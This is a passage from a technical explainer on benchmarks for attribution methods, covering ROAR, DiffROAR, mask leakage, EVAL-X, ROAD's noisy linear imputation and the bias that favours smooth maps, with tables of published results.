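| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every model and dataset. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients is best on both sets of film reviews and worst on all three bAbI tasks. On SNLI, it is worse than random for the LSTM but best for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, and that Integrated Gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation as a gradient, is rarely worth it. Some of the differences are uncertain, though. The 95% interval for the −27.9 figure runs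 from about −77 to −10.

Recomputation mattered most on the Diabetes dataset, whose records average more than 2,000 tokens and repeat a lot of information. With either model, gradients and input times gradient beat random masking there only under Recursive ROAR. This is evidence against the view that deep networks don't need recomputation, at least for text.

A RACU score also depends on how redundant the data is. In the three-pixel example, accuracy doesn't fall until both copies are removed, so even the best ranking scores only 31%. A method's lower score on one dataset than on another therefore doesn't by itself show that the method was less faithful there.

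### A score for a different network

Recomputing importance worsens the mismatch between the model being explained and the model being scored. After the first round, each ranking comes from a retrained model, and by the time half the tokens have been removed, the most recent removals are based on importance scores from the fifth model in the chain. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a model architecture, not a specific trained model.

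Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR, too, scores a model that shares only its architecture with the original. They argue that a drop in accuracy still very likely indicates that the removed inputs informed the original model, while no drop indicates that they were redundant or of no use to it. An input can be of no use because its information is in a form the model can't exploit, such as a nonlinear pattern when the model is linear. A retrained linear model can't use that pattern either, so ROAR behaves as intended.

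The weaker part of this argument is the inference that a drop reflects what the original model used. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) construct a case with two random pixels, where the label equals the first and the second is noise. If the model relies on the second pixel, a faithful map ranks it highest. Removing that pixel leaves the first one, which still gives the label, so the map scores badly. Song and colleagues then alter the map so that it always ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the model does. The altered map contains no information about the model, but it scores better because removing the first pixel removes all the image's information about the label.

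The same thing can happen with a reasonable model, not just in the extreme case of one that relies on pure noise. Suppose pixel A always matches the label, pixel B matches it 90% of the time, and the original network learned to use only B. A faithful map ranks B first, but if B is removed, a new network can learn A and reach 100% accuracy. Removing A instead leaves accuracy at 90%, so ROAR gives a better score to a map that wrongly ranks A first.

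How often this happens depends on how similar the two networks are. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) write that a key assumption of ROAR is that the retrained model learns the same features as the original. They cite studies in which separate training runs with the same architecture learned similar features. But ROAR also changes the training data by deleting the highest-ranked pixels. The assumption is therefore least secure when most of the image has been deleted, which is where the 2019 study found the widest gaps between methods.

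The score is still useful for some purposes. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses both kinds of test, describes ROAR as more a measure of how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset, whereas AOPC measures a particular model. Someone choosing a method to use on many similar models may reasonably want an average over retrained networks, but someone checking an explanation of one deployed classifier needs a test of that classifier, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar argue in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023). They keep the recomputation but train the model to accept masked text from the start, so the test needs no retraining.

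### DiffROAR: the top of the ranking against the bottom

Shah and colleagues used retraining to test an assumption behind many attribution methods, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They define the predictive power of a set of pixels as the best accuracy that a given architecture can reach when it sees only those pixels. Their score, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of a ranking:

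$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{PredPower}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{PredPower}(\text{bottom } k)$$

To estimate it, they keep the top-ranked share $k$ of pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network. They then repeat this, keeping the bottom-ranked share instead. The second term is therefore an ordinary ROAR accuracy. A positive score means the higher-ranked pixels are more informative to a new network, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

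In the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues for a tenth of the pixels, the difference between the two ends of the ranking is 0.9 points for signed gradients and 52 points for SmoothGrad-Squared. Shah and colleagues rank gradients by magnitude, so the sign of the gradient can't explain their results.

They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images with small changes designed to mislead them. Each figure is an average over five runs. MLPs are simple networks without convolutions, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet images into ten broad classes.

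| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive | Positive and larger |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | Near zero at most shares | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative below about 40% kept | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative below about 40% kept | Positive |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Allowing larger alterations during adversarial training raised the scores further. With a fifth of the pixels kept, ordinary networks of three other architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, and adversarially trained ones scored about 15. Changing the training settings or filling the removed pixels with noise instead of zeros made no important difference on CIFAR-10.

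DiffROAR does not solve the problem of redundancy. Shah and colleagues describe a dataset in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. All features are then equally informative, so every ranking scores zero. DiffROAR also scores retrained models instead of the original, so a negative score could mean either that the gradients misrepresent the original network or that the original network relied on pixels that a new one learns less from.

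To settle this for one case, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they knew what part of the image the network used. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, in random positions. The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. The gradients of ordinary networks still marked both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. This check needs no retraining, so a changed model can't be why the gradients marked the pattern.

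When the digit always appeared in the top half, the gradients of ordinary networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients also mark places where evidence appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion had the same fault on BlockMNIST. The researchers accept that such a gradient may correctly describe how the output would change if parts of a digit appeared in the empty half. But a person reading the heatmap would probably think the square pattern had influenced the prediction.

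## Class information leaked by the removed region, and noisy linear imputation

A network retrained on images with missing pixels can also learn from which pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A reasonable attribution method marks the object, so the experimenter removes pixels on the left of some images and on the right of others. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the removed pixels. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a correct attribution map a bad score.

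Mask leakage occurs when the shape or position of the removed region itself reveals something about the correct class. It can also make a useless map look good when the experimenter removes the least relevant pixels first. Suppose the lowest-ranked pixels are always at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other, whatever the image shows. A retrained network can then predict the class perfectly from the position of the removed region, which gives the map the best possible score. If the experimenter removes the most relevant pixels first, leakage counts against the method, because high accuracy is then a bad score. This may partly explain why ROAR and KAR, the version that keeps the top pixels, ranked some methods in nearly opposite orders.

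### Attribution methods that encode the prediction

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had already found an extreme form of leakage in attribution methods that are themselves neural networks. Methods such as L2X and INVASE train two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and chooses some of its pixels. A predictor then names the class from the chosen pixels, with the rest masked. This training is meant to teach the selector to find the pixels that matter.

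On the handwritten digits of MNIST, L2X could reach 96.0% accuracy with one chosen pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and passed the answer to the predictor through the position of the pixel it chose. An MNIST image has 784 pixel positions, and ten are enough to encode the digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature selected. Under these conditions, the best solution for the two networks selects at most one feature per example.

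The same trick can hide an important feature. In the artificial data, the sign of one feature decided which group of other features produced the label. The selector could leave out the deciding feature because its choice of group indicated which rule applied. L2X and INVASE selected that feature in only 24 to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset.

ROAR trains its new network on images masked in the same way, so it can learn the signal too. To prevent this, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains the evaluating network on images from which a coin flip removes each pixel. These masks contain no information about the class, so the network has nothing to gain from learning to read them. Here are their MNIST results, including those for REAL-X, their own method, which trains its predictor on random masks as well:

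| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% that guessing would give. Some of this fall may have occurred because the evaluating network was trained on images with about half their pixels, and probably never on one with a single pixel. But Jethani and colleagues also compared EVAL-X with separate networks trained for each subset of features and found similar results.

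Random masks don't stop every kind of encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a test on film reviews in which the researchers took only the predicted label from the model and chose words statistically associated with it. Ten words per review gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to pass as a genuine explanation. EVAL-X prevents a network from learning what a position means, but words typical of the predicted label are still evidence for it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding formally and prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They propose another score, STRIPE-X, that does.

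One sign of leakage is that a network does better with the selected features than with the whole input, even though those features contain no information that the whole input lacks. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports this sign in methods that explain one class, but not in methods that explain the model's whole distribution over classes. This matters for ROAR because Hooker and colleagues computed every map for the class that the network predicted, so the mask depended partly on the prediction.

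### Separating the mask from the pixels

Nobody trains ordinary attribution methods to pass on a signal, but Rong and colleagues show that their masks leak as well. Their analysis uses mutual information as a substitute for accuracy. The two are related but not interchangeable. With two equally common classes and $I$ bits of information about the class, the best possible accuracy lies between these limits:

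$$\frac{1+I}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}(1-I)$$

Here $H_2^{-1}$ converts uncertainty about a yes-or-no question into the corresponding share of correct answers. With 0.19 bits of information, as in the first section's example of a pixel that is bright in three quarters of the cat pictures, accuracy can range from about 59% to 75%. More information usually allows higher accuracy, but not always.

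Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the experimenter has removed pixels and filled the gaps. Together, the mask and the filled image contain a certain amount of information about the class. We can count the mask first and then add whatever the image contributes, or count the image first and then add whatever the mask contributes. The total is the same:

$$I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M) \;=\; I(C;x') + I(C;M \mid x')$$

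Rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} \;=\; \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

- The outcome is what the filled image reveals about the class. It limits how well a retrained network can do.
- The feature information is what the filled image adds if the mask is already known. Rong and colleagues consider this the quantity a test should measure.
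- The mask information is what the mask reveals by itself.
- The mitigator is what the mask would still add if the filled image is already known.

A constant fill makes the mitigator vanish. All the removed pixels have exactly the same colour, which few of the remaining pixels will match, so a network can reconstruct the mask from the image. No uncertainty about the mask is left once the image is known, and the mitigator cannot be larger than that uncertainty:

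$$0 \;\le\; I(C;M \mid x') \;\le\; H(M \mid x') = 0$$

The outcome then includes the full mask information, with nothing to offset it.

The left-or-right task illustrates the terms. Suppose the object is on the left in half the images and on the right in the other half, the background gives no clue about which side it is on, and the experimenter removes exactly the object. All values are in bits.

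| Case | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fill that matches the background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching fill, but the object's shadow remains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a constant fill, the retrained network reads the answer from the hole. With a fill that hides the hole, it can only guess.

The third row has the same numbers as the constant fill, although the network now gets the answer from real pixels that the map failed to mark. This is a weakness in the identity. Feature information counts only what the image adds to the mask, and here the mask already gives the whole answer, so the shadow adds no feature information. The four terms therefore can't show how much of a network's accuracy comes from leakage, but changing the fill to hide the hole can. The outcome then falls from 1 bit to 0 if there is no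 shadow, and stays at 1 if there is one.

### What a network learns from masks alone

To find out how much class information real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 84.5% of the intact test images correctly. The researchers then computed maps with eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

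Next they trained new networks on the masks alone, so each input was just a pattern of removed and remaining positions. With the masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for networks that saw the full photographs. The masks therefore contained a great deal of information about the class.

That alone doesn't prove leakage, because a large mitigator could cancel it. Rong and colleagues therefore trained a small network with three convolutional layers to judge whether each pixel was original or filled in. When the fill was the mean colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so a classifier could recover the masks just as easily.

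They conclude that the pixel values "do not play an important role in the evaluation". The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it shows that a network could rely on the masks but not that it ignores the pixels when it has both. Another of their results does suggest that retrained networks rely heavily on the masks. When the top 10% of pixels according to Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad were replaced with a constant, a retrained network reached 74.94% accuracy. When the top 50% were replaced, accuracy was 74.95%, so removing another 40% of the pixels did not reduce it.

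Mask leakage may also help explain the 2019 finding that several attribution methods did no better than a random order. Masks from an attribution method or the Sobel edge filter depend on the image, so they can contain information about the class, which would raise the retrained network's accuracy and worsen the score. Random masks contain no such information, so the random order may have had an unfair advantage. That would also explain why the edge filter did worse than the random order. The size of the advantage is unknown because Rong and colleagues tested masks from CIFAR-10, not from the photographs in the 2019 study. Leakage can't have been decisive for every method, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random order by a wide margin even though they tended to remove whole objects, whose outlines probably reveal something about the class.

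### Noisy linear imputation

If the mask contains information about the class, the experimenter can at least try to keep the network from seeing the mask. Rong and colleagues call a fill "minimally revealing" if it meets two conditions. The filled image must reveal almost nothing about the mask, and it must reveal nothing more about the mask once the class is known. Because

$$I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x') \;=\; I(x';M) - I(x';M \mid C),$$

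the mask information and the mitigator then nearly cancel. Rong and colleagues concede that no fill can achieve this in general. If the image and the mask both depend on the class, they share at least that much information, as they do in the example with the shadow.

Their practical solution, noisy linear imputation, relies on the similarity between neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and the one directly beside, above or below it is 0.89, and for diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. The method sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

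$$x_p = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in G(p)} x_q$$

Here $D(p)$ stands for the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$ and $G(p)$ for the four diagonal ones. The direct neighbours get twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to one. Some of the neighbours may be missing too, so the values depend on one another. The procedure for each image is:

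1. Write one equation of this form for every missing pixel.
2. Insert the values of the neighbours that remain, and treat the missing ones as unknowns.
3. Solve all the equations together, separately for each colour channel.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each solution.

The noise matters because a network could otherwise learn to detect filled pixels by checking whether they are exact averages of their neighbours.

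Take two missing pixels, $a$ and $b$, side by side. Each has seven known neighbours, and suppose that these, multiplied by their weights, contribute 0.40 to $a$ and 0.30 to $b$. Each missing pixel is also a direct neighbour of the other, so the equations are

$$a = 0.40 + \tfrac{1}{6}\,b, \qquad b = 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{6}\,a$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $a = 0.45 + a/36$, so $a \approx 0.463$ and $b \approx 0.377$ before noise is added. Averaging only the known neighbours would give 0.48 for $a$ and 0.36 for $b$, so solving the equations together brings the two values slightly closer together.

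Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve the system quickly even when thousands of pixels are missing. In a large hole, most missing pixels have only missing neighbours, and the filled-in values change gradually from one edge to the other. Before noise is added, no filled-in pixel is brighter than the brightest known pixel around the hole or darker than the darkest.

The small network that detected the constant fill almost perfectly made many more mistakes with noisy linear imputation. But Rong and colleagues ran this check on pixels removed at random. Attribution masks often contain solid patches, and a smooth patch in a detailed photograph is probably easier to spot than scattered single pixels. Noisy linear imputation may therefore hide attribution masks less well than the check suggests.

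Public versions of the program differ, so scores from papers that used different versions may not be comparable. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, and the copy of the original code that ChayanM uploaded to Hugging Face both use a default noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The uploaded copy combines the two removal orders into one score, half the difference between the LeRF and MoRF results, while Quantus uses only MoRF, which removes the most relevant pixels first.

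### ROAD: the same fill without retraining

Noisy linear imputation changed which methods ranked best. With a constant fill and retraining, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of its family of four under MoRF and the best under LeRF, as expected of a method whose masks reveal a lot about the class. With the new fill, SmoothGrad ranked first in both tests, followed in order by plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. This is close to the reverse of the 2019 removal results, in which SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far ahead, although those results came from larger photographs and a different network.

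To measure agreement across all eight methods, Rong and colleagues ranked them at each share of removed pixels and computed Spearman's rank correlation between different versions of the test. The correlation is 1 if two versions put the methods in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The results for CIFAR-10 are:

| Versions compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
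|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained network | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and original network, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original network, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill, the order of removal and whether the network was retrained could each change the ranking almost completely. Retraining made little difference with noisy linear imputation, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses noisy linear imputation and computes scores on the original network.

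ROAD is much faster than ROAR because it skips the retraining. On the same computer, testing Integrated Gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33.3 seconds with ROAD, which is 0.9% of the time according to the paper's table, although the text says 0.7%. The linear fill itself adds time. Retraining with it took 4,686 seconds, longer than ROAR, and scoring the original network with a constant fill took 18 seconds, less than ROAD.

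ROAD also avoids the mismatch that troubled ROAR, because it scores the network that the maps describe. The network still has trouble with the filled images, however, as the accuracies for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad show:

| Top pixels removed | Original network, constant fill | Original network, linear fill | Retrained network, linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.06% | 67.66% | 69.72% |
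| 50% | 14.67% | 45.63% | 67.52% |
| 90% | 10.90% | 24.55% | 60.37% |

Noisy linear imputation almost closes the gap between the original and retrained networks when a tenth of the pixels are removed, but the original network is 22 points behind when half are removed. With this imputation, retraining is therefore largely unnecessary for ranking these methods on CIFAR-10, although heavily filled images are still not normal input for the original network.

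Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. This is plausible for the retrained networks, but agreement rose by nearly as much for the original network, which had never trained on images with holes and so could not have learned to infer the class from a hole's position. Its rankings probably became more consistent because the new fill disrupts its predictions less.

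*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on ImageNet with three classifiers, on the grounds that ordinary deletion and insertion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed region. The paper's own method had the best LeRF score on all three classifiers and the best MoRF score on one. Like ROAD, deletion and insertion tests score a network that has not been retrained on the altered images, so ROAD's advantage over them probably comes mainly from using images that disturb the network less. The outline of a removed region can still mislead such a network if it resembles an object.

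### A generative fill and larger photographs

Rong and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to generate plausible content. On CIFAR-10, the GAN fill hid the mask better than the linear fill. They still recommend the linear fill because the GAN needs separate training and tuning, sometimes adds false features (such as new patterns on a dog's coat), and produces artefacts when 90% of the pixels are missing.

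They repeated the comparisons on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes, with a ResNet-50. This meant training more than 1,000 networks. The correlations from both additional experiments are:

| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, GAN | Food-101, constant | Food-101, linear | Food-101, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained network | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| MoRF and LeRF, original network | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
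| Retrained and original network, MoRF | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Retrained and original network, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN fill produced much less agreement between MoRF and LeRF than the linear fill did, 0.32 against 0.61 with retraining and −0.07 against 0.58 without. This is hard to reconcile with leakage being the main reason the two removal orders disagreed, because the GAN fill hides the mask best and so should have brought them closest together. The features the GAN invents may have disturbed the rankings, but the experiments can't separate that effect from leakage.

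The case for skipping retraining holds up well on Food-101, where results with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.81 in both removal orders. The case for consistency does not hold up, because without retraining, as in ROAD, the agreement between MoRF and LeRF fell from 0.32 with a constant fill to −0.03 with ROAD's linear fill. The main text nevertheless describes the Food-101 results as supporting those from CIFAR-10. The appendix acknowledges the decrease and notes that the methods' curves are often so close on this dataset that small differences change the ranking.

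Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. This is reasonable, but it also applies to CIFAR-10. If MoRF and LeRF can disagree for good reasons, a fill that makes them agree isn't necessarily more accurate.

Even if the two orders should always match, agreement would be weak evidence of correctness, because both versions of the test use the same fill and can share its faults. A fill that favoured smooth maps could favour them in both orders, making the rankings consistent but wrong. None of these experiments had a known correct ranking to compare with. They also covered only eight methods from two families, and six of the methods average over noise. The reported uncertainty in the correlations is about 0.01 on CIFAR-10, but this reflects repeated training runs with the same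 eight methods and doesn't show how the correlations would change with other methods, such as Grad-CAM.

Other methods prevent leakage without disguising the removed region. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes adapting the network with masks that don't depend on the attribution map, much as EVAL-X does. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead uses images to which the experimenter has added a pattern that changes the network's prediction. The experimenter has the clean version of each image, so they can replace the highest-ranked pixels with the clean ones instead of inventing a fill. The paper argues that the mask then leaks negligible information about the class, if any.

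## Why smooth maps and solid blocks score well

The shape of a mask can affect the score even when the shape contains no information about the class. A network can often guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing block. An attribution method whose maps form solid patches therefore hides more information with the same number of pixels, which gives it a better ROAR score.

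The effect is easy to calculate for a single row of pixels. Suppose that neighbouring pixels have a correlation of $\rho$, which shrinks by the same factor with each further step. If the nearest surviving pixels are $m$ steps away on both sides, the best linear guess leaves this share of the missing pixel's variance unexplained:

$$u(m) = \frac{1-\rho^{2m}}{1+\rho^{2m}}$$

Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring pixels on CIFAR-10. At that correlation, the share of a missing pixel's variance that the remaining pixels can't explain is 12% for a single missing pixel, 52% for the middle of a nine-pixel gap and 82% for the middle of a 19-pixel gap.

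Random removal leaves few large gaps. Even with 90% of the pixels gone, a missing pixel has a 57% chance of having at least one remaining pixel among its eight neighbours, and a 92% chance of having one in the 5×5 square centred on it.

### One rectangle against scattered pixels

Song and colleagues, who first posted their paper in 2023 and presented a revised version at a 2026 workshop, measured this effect with two rankings that ignore the model. PixelRandom removes pixels at random, while BlockRandom removes one random rectangle of the same total area. They applied ROAR to CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and obtained these accuracies after retraining:

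| Share removed | PixelRandom | BlockRandom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Removing 10% of the image as one rectangle lowered accuracy more than removing 70% of it as scattered pixels. BlockRandom would therefore be an excellent attribution method by the usual reading of ROAR, even though it uses no information about the network or the photograph.

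Part of the difference comes from the rectangle's position. A rectangle that covers 90% of an image must be at least 90% as wide and 90% as tall, so it always hides the middle 80% in each direction. Any rectangle that covers more than half the image hides its centre, where the bird usually is. BlockRandom therefore combines a solid shape with a central position. Position matters less at 10%, where the rectangle can miss the centre, but accuracy was still almost ten points lower than with scattered pixels.

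The CUB-200 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas ROAR requires random initial weights. Pretraining may have made the networks more robust to scattered gaps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet networks of Hooker and colleagues started from random weights and were about as robust to random removal.

### Blurring a map cannot add information about the model

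BlockRandom is an artificial ranking that nobody would propose as an explanation. To find out whether the same bias affects real attribution maps, Song and colleagues blurred the maps before ranking the pixels. Their argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

Let $X$ be the image, $A$ the attribution map, and $Z$ the trained model together with the attribution method. Let $\tilde A$ be the map after a processing step that uses only the map itself and, possibly, some independent random numbers. Then

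$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \;\le\; I(Z;A \mid X)$$

For a known image, the processed map can contain no more information about the model and the method than the original map did. The inequality is conditioned on the image because the map depends on both the image and the model, whose influences would otherwise be hard to separate.

A retrained network's accuracy depends on how much information about the class remains in the damaged image. Blurring a map changes which pixels the experimenter removes, so it can reduce that information without adding information about the model to the map. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't by itself show that a map contains more information about the model.

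The two-pixel case from the discussion of redundant pixels makes the point with numbers. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the first pixel. The attribution map is (2, 1) for half the cases and (1, 2) for the other half, depending on which pixel the model or the method treats as important. The experimenter removes the higher-ranked pixel by setting it to 0. A retrained network then sees three kinds of image:

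| Altered image | Share of images | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 1 | 100% |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 0 | 75% |
| (0, 1) | 25% | Either | 50% |

The best attainable accuracy is $0.25 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 75\%$. Now process the map with

$$\tilde A = (A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

Both original maps add up to 3, so both become $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$. The processed map has lost all its information about the model and no longer shows which pixel the model or method treated as important. The score still improves, because the experimenter now always removes the first pixel, which leaves only noise and lowers the best attainable accuracy to 50%.

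The processing step depends on the data, because its designer had to know which pixel determines the label. If the step added $\varepsilon$ instead of subtracting it, the experimenter would always remove the second pixel, and accuracy would rise to 100%. Destroying information about the model improves the score only if the new ranking happens to suit the data. Blurring often suits photographs because neighbouring pixels share information and objects occupy connected regions.

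### Blurring real maps

Song and colleagues tried two simple filters. The Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, using a standard deviation of one pixel. The maximum filter replaces each score with the highest score in a window three pixels wide. They tested nine attribution or baseline maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, removing 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels and averaging the results over five trials. This gave 81 comparisons for each filter.

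In ROAR, the maximum filter lowered accuracy in 74 of the 81 comparisons and the Gaussian filter in 76. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. The direction is consistent, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that individual differences can be small. The comparisons aren't independent, since each map appears three times, with three different fractions of pixels removed.

The same filters lowered accuracy in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons in ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their surroundings. Its noisy linear imputation makes the mask's location harder to see but can't restore the contents of a large hole. It can restore much of what scattered removal destroys, because it also estimates missing pixels from their neighbours, so it might increase the advantage of solid masks. The counts are slightly higher than those for ROAR, but the difference is too small to test this. Song and colleagues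 also describe retrained accuracy as their measure for both tests, whereas ROAD normally scores the original network, so its ordinary scores may respond differently to blur.

### Total variation

To compare the smoothness of different maps, Song and colleagues used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. A common version for a map $a$ is

$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \sum_{i,j} |a_{i+1,j}-a_{i,j}| + |a_{i,j+1}-a_{i,j}|$$

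For a yes-or-no mask, total variation counts the borders between removed and remaining pixels. Removing 100 isolated pixels gives a total variation of 400, while removing a block of 10 by 10 pixels gives 40, provided that no removed pixel touches the edge of the image.

Song and colleagues averaged the total variation over the training images and fitted a straight line between it and the accuracy of the retrained network. Smoother maps tended to produce lower accuracy. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, for squared maps without any filter:

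| Share removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A single number that ignores which pixels a map marks therefore predicts most of the differences in score. But each line covers only a few maps, so one or two extreme ones could strongly affect $R^2$. The relationship also can't show that smoothness causes the better scores, because better methods might happen to produce smoother maps. The filters provide stronger evidence because they start from the same maps and change only the processing.

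Grad-CAM was an exception, with no clear effect from either filter. Song and colleagues attribute this to its coarse grid, which already gives a smooth map that a small filter barely changes. This would be expected if the filters improve other maps by making them smoother. Nine of the 81 comparisons for each filter use Grad-CAM, and these may include many of the few cases in which accuracy didn't fall.

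### An earlier smoothing test

Khakzar and colleagues suspected in 2019 that gaps in grainy masks left parts of each feature visible to a retrained network. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on their own attribution method, InputIBA. The method adds noise to the input and searches for the parts that must stay clear to preserve the prediction. Unlike Grad-CAM, it produces scores at the image's full resolution.

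In Zhang and colleagues' ROAR test on CIFAR-10, removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP, a method based on game theory, hardly lowered accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. InputIBA, its predecessor IBA, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did much better. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth mask that preserves the prediction, scored slightly better than InputIBA. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was because the two methods produce smoother maps. When they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the difference disappeared.

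The researchers had an interest in explaining why their method ranked behind two others, but the test is direct because the network and the underlying scores stay the same. The result explains only the small gap among the successful methods. InputIBA already did far better than Integrated Gradients before smoothing, so a fine-grained map can also do well in ROAR. Its masks may still have been more solid than those of Integrated Gradients, and the experiment doesn't measure how much that contributed.

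### Changing the whole image instead of removing pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) propose a test that uses no mask, first presented at a workshop in 2023. They object that ordinary removal is all-or-none, because a pixel keeps all its information until the experimenter removes it. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. An attribution of (1, 2, 0) matches this difference better than (2, 1, 0) does. ROAR registers the loss at the same point for both, because a retrained network can distinguish the images until the first two pixels are both gone.

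GOAR changes the image gradually:

1. Subtract the attribution map, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the image.
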